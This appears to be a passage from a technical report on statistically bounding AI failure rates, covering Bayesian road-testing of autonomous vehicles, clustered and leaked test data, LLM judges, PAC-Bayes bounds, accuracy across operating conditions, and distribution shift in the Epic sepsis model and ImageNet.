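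Other starting values in the same formula show why critics say the result depends mainly on the prior. At 50% prior confidence, the distance is about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical answer. At 95%, it is zero, because the assessor was already confident enough in the claim before any driving. The saving of 200 million miles in the first case comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence.

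Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list evidence that could support such a figure, including independent verification, robustness analysis, experience with comparable systems and formal methods for eliciting expert judgment. Zhao and colleagues hope to get much of this evidence from simple backup systems that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. This is a reasonable way to gain some prior confidence, but a backup that works correctly still has to detect every danger. An earlier paper on the same method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), conceded that finding support for priors strong enough for the reliability now wanted "remains an unsolved problem".

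The method partly restrains an optimistic assessor. No amount of failure-free driving can establish a limit below the target, because the assessor never expressed a belief about lower rates. Failures also greatly increase the mileage the method requires. With 43 fatalities, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 79 billion miles to support a claim of 20% better than human drivers, whereas a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 6.4 billion.

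Most of that difference comes from the lower limit on the failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The worst prior now places the 90% at this lower limit, where even one fatality would be almost impossible, so the fatalities count heavily against the belief that the car is safe. Raising the lower limit to 10⁻¹² cuts the distance from 79 billion to about 45 billion miles, even though nobody could measure either rate.

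Salako and Muhammad found a related problem with the records themselves. They consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the monitor fails once after the assessor has reached 95% confidence. If the log shows only "one failure", a finite number of further successes restores the confidence. If the log also shows the type, and the assessor has set no separate lower limit for each type, the confidence drops to zero and no further testing can restore it. This happens because, under the worst prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, a good monitor never fails in that way. Leaving the type out of the log therefore makes the system look better, even though the assessor used a "conservative" method. Setting a lower limit for each type of failure solves the problem, but the assessor needs evidence for those limits too.

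The same approach can handle a software update. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles in the first example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparent paradox by the assessor's weaker starting point, because the assessor was strongly and directly confident that the old version met its target but knows the new version only by comparison.

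### Cases that are not independent

Both kinds of calculation assume that the tests are independent. Camera tests often break this assumption. A tester who records 50 train runs and takes 30 video frames from each has 1,500 frames but only 50 encounters with an obstacle. If the camera detects a person in one frame, it will probably detect the same person in the next.

The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results from the same run resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With *m* cases per run, the effective sample size is approximately

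*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

This follows from the formula for clustered standard errors that Bowyer and colleagues discuss, which adds the covariance of every pair of cases in a cluster to the ordinary variance. With an invented value of ρ = 0.5, the 1,500 frames give about as much information as 97 independent ones. If the camera passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%, compared with 0.2% for 1,500 independent frames.

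A tester who saw no failures cannot estimate ρ from the results, because they show no variation. The tester can safely count each run as a single case that fails if any of its frames fails. Fifty runs without a failure then give an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of runs with a failure, and if the runs are equally long, the same limit holds for the share of failed frames. Language-model tests have the same structure when several questions are about one passage. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with the cluster correction still covered the true value too rarely in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the intended coverage at every test size.

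*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the case where an assessor isn't sure that the tests are independent. As a run of successes gets longer, the assessor's confidence in the bound eventually falls. A very long run is consistent with a highly reliable system, but also with a process in which each result tends to repeat the previous one. A few scattered failures can let confidence grow again, presumably because they show that results change from one test to the next.

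### Reused, leaked and mislabelled cases

A test set gives a valid bound for a system that the developer fixed before seeing the results. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the 1,497-case test and sells one that passes. If every version has a true failure rate of 0.2% and the versions fail independently, each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A simple correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of versions, which lowers it from 5% to 0.25% and raises the required test size to 2,993 cases.

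The correction works for 20 versions that existed before the test, but not if the developer looks at the failures after each attempt and repairs them, because the test cases have then become training data. The tester needs new cases or has to keep the old ones hidden and report only the final result.

Test questions can also get into the training data by accident, especially for language models trained on large parts of the web. If 30% of the cases have leaked and the model has memorised their answers, a true failure rate of 10% on new cases appears as 7% (invented figures). Adding more cases with the same share of leaks doesn't correct this error. A tester who can put an upper limit on the leaked share can count only the remaining cases. If a model passes all 1,497 cases but up to 30% have leaked, about 1,048 count, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.29%. The US National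 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers for this reason (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

The count of failures also depends on judging each answer correctly. Many evaluators now leave this to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other systems, and check a sample of its grades against human ones. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary statistical tests on the judge's grades often indicated differences between systems where none existed. For grades on a rating scale, the risk of such false differences was highest, by most measures, when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference.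 For pass-or-fail grades, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

Arawjo corrects for the bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. In an invented example, the judge finds failures in 6% of 2,000 answers. People check a random 200 of those answers and find failures in 9%, while the judge found failures in 5% of the same 200. The judge's rate was 4 percentage points too low on the checked sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 10%. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the number of human labels. If the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades is 0.4, adding the judge improves precision about as much as having one and a half times as many human labels. Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

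### The benchmark and the questions it stands for

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so its test score varies randomly with both the choice of questions and the answers it gives on a particular run. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark might have included.

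With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the benchmark estimate is *W*/(*nK*), where *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. For generalized accuracy, the variance also includes *B*/*n*, where *B* is the variance in the model's success rate between questions. Increasing *K* reduces *W*/(*nK*) but not *B*/*n*.

The two agents that each succeed 80% of the time show the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. On 100 questions, one agent always answers the same 80 correctly and fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, but the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy extends about 8 points either way, and repeating the test does not narrow it. The other agent has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Running each question ten times narrows its 95% interval to about 2.5 points either way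 for both measures.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, compares intervals from different methods for GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of similar questions) but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, so a buyer choosing between them would have no good reason to expect the higher-scoring model to do better on new questions.

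A generalized linear mixed model narrows the intervals further. It uses the results of all the language models together to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It requires assumptions about how abilities and difficulties vary, some of which the evaluator can check. The method also separates variation between runs from variation between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, answers to the same question varied less between runs, and results varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacy task, while the penguin task needs more questions.

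A performance bound has to use generalized accuracy because users will ask their own questions. This makes the interval wider, but the extra width doesn't correct for a benchmark whose questions differ from those in the operational profile.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a Bayesian version of such models for tests with several levels, such as questions within subjects within domains. Agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results for each evaluation. HiBayES makes up for this by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards those of related groups, most strongly when the group has little data.

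In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The average over all the answers is about 78%, because there were far more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both, so the size of each benchmark doesn't decide the result. The overall figure still needs weights from the operational profile, because a programmer who uses the model for coding 90% of the time should expect about 51%.

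Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection about priors by saying that evaluators state them, so others can criticise them, and they recommend weak priors that the data can easily override. This defence is convincing with 8,000 answers, but less so for a bound on rare failures, where the tester may have seen no failures at all. Partial pooling needs similar care. If a camera was tested on only five foggy cases and hundreds of clear ones, pooling them will make the fog estimate look better unless the model allows for a large difference between the two conditions.

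### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory tries to bound a model's error using the data that the developer trained it on, without a separate test. The oldest results are called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that training chooses one model out of *M* candidates and that the training set has *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

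true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)]

The term ln *M* accounts for choosing a model after looking at the data. It extends the correction for trying 20 versions on one test set to every model that training could have produced. With a single model fixed in advance, ln *M* is zero and the formula becomes a bound for an ordinary held-out test. This bound is loose when failures are close to zero. After 1,497 tests without a failure, it gives 3.2%, while the binomial calculation gives 0.2%.

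The added term is very large for modern networks. A model with a million 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 million forms, so ln *M* is about 11 million. With a million training examples, the formula adds 235 percentage points to the training error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such a bound vacuous, because the error cannot exceed 100% anyway, and notes that classical bounds are often vacuous for large networks. The added term can be large even when choosing only a prompt. There are so many possible 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that, with 1,000 examples, the term is about 34 points.

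PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the penalty for choosing among candidate models by treating the candidates unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible model a prior probability. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the bound then depends on the chosen model's prior probability and its performance in the sample, and that it holds for any training method. The prior has a different role here than in the road-testing example. The bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance, though a bad choice makes it loose.

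A common prior gives a higher probability to models with short descriptions. If software can compress the trained model to 100,000 bits, the ln *M* in the formula becomes 100,000 × ln 2, or about 69,000. With a million examples, the added term is then 19 points, which is still large but no longer meaningless. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead describes a model by a small selection of concepts from a fixed pool. If the selection is 1,000 concepts from a pool of 100,000 (invented numbers), a value of at most about 5,600 replaces ln *M*, and the added term for a million examples is at most about 5 points. The bound also includes terms for the difference between the original model and its simplified version.

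Several recent papers obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models:

- *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models far enough that, for a fixed set of 2 billion training tokens, the bound gets tighter as the model grows. An earlier approach stored each parameter in 4 bits and gave competitive bounds only for small models trained on a lot of data.
- The work on verifiable rewards, where a program can check each answer, covers models that a developer has trained further after the main training. The bound has to pay only for the change in the parameters, and the researchers compress that change.
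- *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a tighter form of the bound to models that grade other systems' output.

These results are an advance, particularly in explaining why large models work on data they haven't seen, but they are less useful to a buyer who wants a limit on failures. The *Requential Coding* bound, for example, applies to the loss in predicting each next token, which doesn't translate directly into a rate of wrong answers. If the buyer can obtain a few thousand fresh, correctly labelled cases, the binomial calculation is simpler, usually gives a much tighter bound, and doesn't require access to the model's parameters or training data.

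Learning-theory bounds depend on the same assumption about conditions as the binomial bound. The work on LLM judges, for instance, defines observed and true error for independent samples from one distribution. So a judge's certificate based on English essays doesn't cover legal contracts, however tight the bound is.

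## Mapping performance across conditions and setting a limit

A bound from a representative test set limits the average failure rate, so a system can meet it and still fail often in some conditions. Suppose a buyer requires a vehicle recogniser to be right 90% of the time at distances of 1 to 5 km. A tester runs it on 200 images at each whole kilometre, and it gets 196, 192, 186, 178 and 160 of them right (invented figures). It is right on 91.2% of all 1,000 images, which appears to meet the requirement, but it gets 20% of the images at 5 km wrong.

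Real classifiers show the same pattern. Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi (2021), in *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, examined two classifiers that label faces as male or female and two that name the animal in a picture. Mean accuracy was fairly high for all four, but it was extremely low in the worst tenth of attribute combinations and close to perfect in the best. Piratla and colleagues propose that suppliers publish accuracy as a surface over the conditions, so that customers can look up the accuracy for the conditions that matter to them.

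### The image-fusion experiment

Blasch and colleagues used a limit on distance to illustrate their proposal for certifying AI. Their images came from a database for developing target-recognition software, which contains mid-wave infrared images, greyscale visible-light images and motion images made from pairs of successive visible frames. They looked at three distances, three views and many methods of image fusion, which combines the infrared and visible images of a scene into one. They reported results for two of the methods. One is anisotropic diffusion, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, and the other uses a convolutional neural network. Each cell of the table gives the value for diffusion first, then the value for the network. Higher values are always better.

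| Measure | What it captures | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Content kept from the source images | 2.10 / 1.99 | 2.10 / 2.00 | 2.02 / 1.93 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Freedom from added noise | 62.03 / 61.14 | 61.86 / 61.06 | 62.59 / 61.63 |
| Gradient-based score | Edges kept | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.46 |
| Structural similarity | Likeness to the source images | 1.54 / 1.44 | 1.51 / 1.47 | 1.53 / 1.48 |
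| Standard deviation | Contrast | 52.74 / 60.33 | 52.56 / 59.51 | 47.59 / 51.73 |
| Spatial frequency | Fine detail | 6.17 / 10.15 | 6.69 / 9.84 | 6.92 / 9.27 |

At every distance, diffusion scores better on three measures and the network on the other three. Diffusion took 0.054 seconds at the first distance and the network 40.8 seconds, about 750 times as long. Blasch and colleagues use a separate graph, which plots accuracy against distance for fused images and for visible images alone, to suggest that a certificate for fusion could cover distances of less than 4 km.

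The example sets a limit but lacks nearly everything else a statistical bound needs. The table numbers its distances 1 to 3 without giving kilometres, and its measures describe image quality, not the share of targets that a recogniser gets right. It gives no sample sizes or intervals (its standard deviation measures contrast). Most of the measures hardly change with distance, so there is no obvious distance at which to set the limit. Blasch and colleagues also don't state a required accuracy, so a comparison with visible-only images can show a buyer that fusion helps, but not whether it helps enough. They call the example notional and leave performance bounds on a larger data set to further research.

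### Five distances and one limit

The missing parts come from the invented test at the start of this section. The values in the table come from applying the exact binomial calculation to the errors at each distance and subtracting the result from 100%.

| Distance | Correct out of 200 | Observed accuracy | Lower limit at 95% confidence | Lower limit corrected for five distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
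| 1 km | 196 | 98% | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| 2 km | 192 | 96% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 3 km | 186 | 93% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| 4 km | 178 | 89% | 84.7% | 82.8% |
| 5 km | 160 | 80% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

The observed accuracies support a limit of 3 km, while the lower limits support only 2 km. The recogniser may well be good enough at 3 km, but a test on 200 images can't rule out an accuracy slightly below 90%. If the recogniser had got 279 of 300 images right at that distance, which is also 93%, the lower limit would have been 90.1%.

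The last column corrects for multiple comparisons. With five independent limits at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 23%. The remedy is the Bonferroni correction, as for 20 versions tried on one test set. Here it means calculating each limit at 99% confidence. The answer is still 2 km, but with other results the correction could change it. If the recogniser had got 189 images right at 2 km, the uncorrected lower limit would have been 91.1% and the corrected one 89.5%.

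A tester who wants only a single cut-off can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The tester starts at 1 km, moves outwards and stops at the first distance that fails. The resulting claim is wrong only if the nearest inadequate distance passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. A tester who instead looks at all five results and reports the best ones still needs the correction.

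### Fitting a curve

The table uses the images at each distance separately, although the results at 2 and 4 km presumably say something about 3 km. Logistic regression uses all of them. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer changes in a straight line with distance. For the invented data, the best fit is

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 4.45 − 0.61 × distance in km

The curve gives 93.2% at 3 km, close to the observed value, with a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of 91.6%. The limit from the 3 km data alone was 89.3%. The confidence band stays above 90% out to about 3.3 km. A band that has to hold at every distance simultaneously is wider, and stays above 90% out to about 3.1 km.

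The gain of more than a kilometre comes entirely from assuming a shape for the curve. The five results lie close to the fitted line, which is reassuring, but the tester took no images at 2.5 km and so could not have detected a dip there.

A regression can cover several conditions, with a coefficient for each and interaction terms where the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, fog may do more harm at long range. To estimate all these coefficients, the tester has to vary the conditions in a planned way, which statisticians call a designed experiment. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* noted in 2025 that such designs are not widely used in the AI literature.

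A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors, including the agent, the task and the reasoning effort. Four of the factors have two levels and two have three, which makes 144 runs. The design is efficient because every comparison between the two agents uses 72 runs of each. But each combination gets only one run, so the results can't show whether a poor one reflects a real weakness or bad luck. The paper leaves repeat runs to future work.

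For conditions on a continuous scale, such as distance or light, testers can spread their test points with a space-filling design. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) reviews the main types. A Latin hypercube, for example, divides each condition's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. The review relates the accuracy of a fitted surface to the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. It covers computer experiments, which typically return a number at each point. A recogniser's answer is only right or wrong, so testers need many images at or near each point to estimate a failure rate.

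### Thousands of cells

Six factors at four levels each make 4,096 combinations, or cells. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate in one cell is at most 10%, a tester needs 29 cases without a failure, or about 119,000 across all cells. With a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 comparisons, each cell needs 108 such cases, and the total exceeds 442,000. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists the need for large test sets across an operating region among the main difficulties for US defence programmes, which have traditionally relied on live tests.

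Even a large data set leaves many cells nearly empty. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Race, age and sex divide the patients into just 32 groups, yet a quarter of them have fewer than 10 members. The evaluation software that Arawjo describes reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report nothing for those groups.

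Hierarchical models fill such gaps by partial pooling, borrowing from the other cells as HiBayES does. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates such a model for benchmark accuracy. The basic calculation, in the form that Herlihy and colleagues use as a comparison, is

estimate = overall mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (cell result − overall mean)

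Here τ² is the variance of true accuracy between cells, and σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's own result. In an invented example, the overall mean is 92%, true accuracies vary between cells with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the recogniser gets 6 of 10 images right in one cell. The formula gives an estimate of about 84% for that cell. This is sensible if the four errors were mostly bad luck, but if the cell's true accuracy is 60%, the estimate is about 24 points too high.

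Intervals from hierarchical models can also miss the true value more often than they should. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated educational assessments for subgroups within US states. The 95% intervals of a standard hierarchical model contained the true value only 72% of the time when the groups were similar, and 50% when they differed. A method that uses the data to set how much to borrow reached 93% in both cases, but was somewhat less precise. AI test data may behave differently, but anyone who uses a hierarchical model for a bound should first simulate some weak cells and check whether the model's limits cover their true values.

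Herlihy and colleagues try to borrow information across groups more selectively. Their regression includes an effect for each race, age band and sex, plus an adjustment for each of the 32 groups. A penalty keeps the adjustments at zero unless the data support them. On the diabetes data, the regression estimated performance in small groups much more accurately than separate calculations did. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. A Bayesian method produced narrower intervals that missed the true values too often. These coverage rates are averages over all the groups, so they don't guarantee correct coverage in the weakest group.

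The same regression can test whether a combination of factors is worse than the separate factors would suggest. Herlihy and colleagues found that race, age and sex helped explain differences in overall accuracy and in false alarms even after they adjusted for patients' medical histories. They detected no differences between groups in the rate of missed patients, but the intervals were very wide, and they warned against reading this as evidence that the groups fare equally well.

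Gaussian processes extend borrowing to a whole surface. The model assumes that accuracy at two points is correlated, and that the correlation fades with distance. Near the test data, the estimate follows the results. Further away, it returns towards an average and its uncertainty grows. Piratla and colleagues used this approach on faces described by 12 yes-or-no attributes, which also make 4,096 cells. When they used an ordinary Gaussian process, the stated uncertainty took too little account of how many images each cell had. They added a second Gaussian process to model the uncertainty, tied it to the number of images, and pooled sparse cells with their nearest neighbours.

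Piratla and colleagues compared the methods using 2,000 labelled images for each of the four classifiers. In the 50 cells with the lowest accuracy, the final version's squared error was 31% to 52% lower than that of a method that assigns the overall average to every cell. Across all cells the advantage was much smaller, and for one of the face classifiers the overall average did slightly better. They scored only cells with at least five images, because they had no reliable true value for the rest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the rarest combinations, where a buyer would most need the model's estimates.

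### What combinatorial coverage counts

Testers who can't fill every cell often try to include at least every pair of values, such as "fog" with "5 km". With six factors at four levels there are 240 such pairs, and each test case contains 15 of them. About twenty well-chosen cases can include them all. Combinatorial coverage is the share of pairs, triples or larger combinations that a data set contains. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues) defines such a measure for comparing data sets. Testers can use this kind of measure to find combinations that occur in the field but are missing from the training or test data.

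The measure describes only the inputs, not the system's answers. Twenty images can achieve 100% pairwise coverage while leaving more than 99% of the 4,096 cells empty. If the recogniser got all twenty right, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 14%, and that limit would hold only if the images were a random sample. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected images for an object detector by pairs, triples and groups of four. The selections resembled the training data less and less as the requirement rose from pairs to groups of four.

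Counting how often each combination appears can reveal gaps in coverage, which are a good reason to collect more cases, but the counts are a poor predictor of the failure rate. In the pilot study *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, which used classical machine-learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that an uneven mix of combinations could raise performance as well as lower it, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect.

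*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) weights the gaps in a test set by how often inputs fall in them, starting from an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. As an invented example, if 40 of 1,000 randomly drawn test images are each the only image in their cell, then about 4% of future images will come from cells that the test set missed. This percentage is more useful to a buyer than the number of empty cells, since inputs may rarely fall in many of them.

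In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that checks a set of simulated near-collisions for both problems. It first checks whether the set reflects the distribution of conditions in the envelope, then checks the combinations. It follows this order because adding data to correct the distribution would change the mix of combinations and invalidate an earlier check of them.

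### The dispute over interpolation

All these maps fill in values between the tested points, and US defence testers doubt that this is justified. DTE&A, the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, writes on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between test points. The office writes that "the absence of an underlying theory for ML systems makes this difficult" and adds that these systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input.

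An engineer who has measured a wing's lift at two nearby speeds can use aerodynamics to predict its lift at speeds in between, but no comparable theory predicts how a neural network that works at 2 and 3 km will behave at 2.5 km.

There is good evidence for the chaotic behaviour. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges, and trained recognition models on them. Starting from views that a model classified correctly, a search program repeatedly made small changes to the settings, staying within the original ranges and keeping the changes that brought the model closer to a mistake. It found a misclassified view in more than 71% of cases by changing the camera's position, by an average of only 1.83%. When it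 changed the lighting, it succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

The standard network was right on only about 75% of randomly drawn views, so it is less surprising that mistakes lay close to many correct answers. A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because its models were more than 99% accurate on random test cases. They were trained to separate two artificial classes of points. Unless the training set was extremely large, the search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point. Raising the number of dimensions from 20 to 100 increased the training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions even 10 million points weren't enough.

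These results mean that testers cannot infer from a recogniser's correct answer on one view that it will be right about the next. A performance bound, however, concerns failure rates, which average over many vehicles, backgrounds and angles. A model's answers can flip from image to image while its failure rate changes gradually with distance. Piratla and colleagues got better results in weak cells by sharing data with similar cells, which is some evidence that rates vary smoothly, at least for image classifiers. Testers have several ways to examine whether this holds for a particular system.

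One way to test for smoothness is to check the fitted curve at a point that wasn't used to fit it. The curve for the invented recogniser predicts 94.9% accuracy at 2.5 km. If the recogniser gets 190 of 200 new images right at that distance, the prediction stands. If it gets 170 right, accuracy dips there, and the curve no longer supports the limit of 3.3 km. Because this check can refute smoothness only at the distances tested, it can't establish smoothness everywhere.

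Denser sampling narrows the gaps between tested conditions. If the tester knew that accuracy never changes by more than 10 points per kilometre, tests 1 km apart would leave an uncertainty of at most 5 points between them, on top of the sampling error. But the tester would need the missing theory to know that maximum rate. Dense sampling also quickly becomes expensive, since ten values for each of six conditions make a million combinations. Simulation lowers the cost per case, but the results are useful only if the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough.

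Adaptive search, as in the experiment by Madan and colleagues, concentrates testing where failures seem likely. Piratla and colleagues instead take the next image from the cell whose estimate is least certain. In most of their comparisons, this lowered the error faster than the alternatives. Testers can also concentrate on the edges of the envelope. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes this as a way to find where a system moves from safe to unsafe operation, but cautions that testers may still miss critical cases and that the results may not carry over to new situations. The failures a search finds show that a weakness exists, but testers have to draw fresh random cases from the suspect region to estimate how common it is.

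Random sampling also avoids part of the dispute. If the tester draws images at random distances between 2 and 3 km instead of taking them all at two fixed points, the binomial calculation gives a valid limit on the average failure rate across that band, for the mix of distances drawn, without assuming smoothness. This is a weaker claim because an average can hide failures at particular distances. If the recogniser always failed between 2.4 and 2.5 km, the average failure rate would rise by only about 10 points. Narrower bands would reveal such a gap, but each needs its own sample and its own share of the correction for multiple comparisons.

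Where there is still too little data, the supplier can narrow the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) allows this for a system that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters over 25 time steps. Its operational design domain may be narrower than the range of possible inputs, either because the data cover parts of that range poorly or because the model performs badly there.

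The supplier then has to measure the remaining envelope with new cases. For example, a test might use 50 images in each of 20 conditions, all with a true failure rate of 10%. If the supplier drops the ten conditions with the most failures, the other ten will typically show a failure rate of about 7% in the same test, although their true rate is still 10%.

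## What can be claimed beyond the tested conditions

Customers will ask how a system will perform in a hospital, on a railway line or with a sensor that the tests didn't include, however carefully the supplier defines the operating envelope. A difference between the inputs or outcomes in the tests and those in use is called a distribution shift. Researchers have measured several large drops in performance after shifts that looked small.

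### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, supplies a model that every 15 minutes recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Fierce Healthcare reports that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83 according to Epic's internal documentation and other data from the company.

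*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted. On 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, the model's AUC was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, about one in eight of them correctly, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

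Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic used billing records to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different way of measuring performance, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the same model elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

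In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUCs at the four systems were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own validation. The first version, running silently in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

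Epic's range was a much better guide this time, but the four systems still differed by ten points, while each system's 95% interval extended only about one point either way. A narrow interval at one hospital therefore doesn't show how the model will perform at another. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases also ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital can't safely copy another's alert threshold. The figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

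### ImageNet, collected twice

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 photographs, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images uploaded to the same website in a similar period and had at least ten paid workers judge whether each image showed the object in its label.

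Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark rebuilt in the same way, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues found that the drop was more likely caused by how they had selected the images than by developers tuning their models on the old test sets for almost a decade. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but the better models lost slightly less and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers built three sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. On the set whose labels 93% of workers accepted on average, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% acceptance and 11.8 points lower at 73%,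 their closest match to the original.

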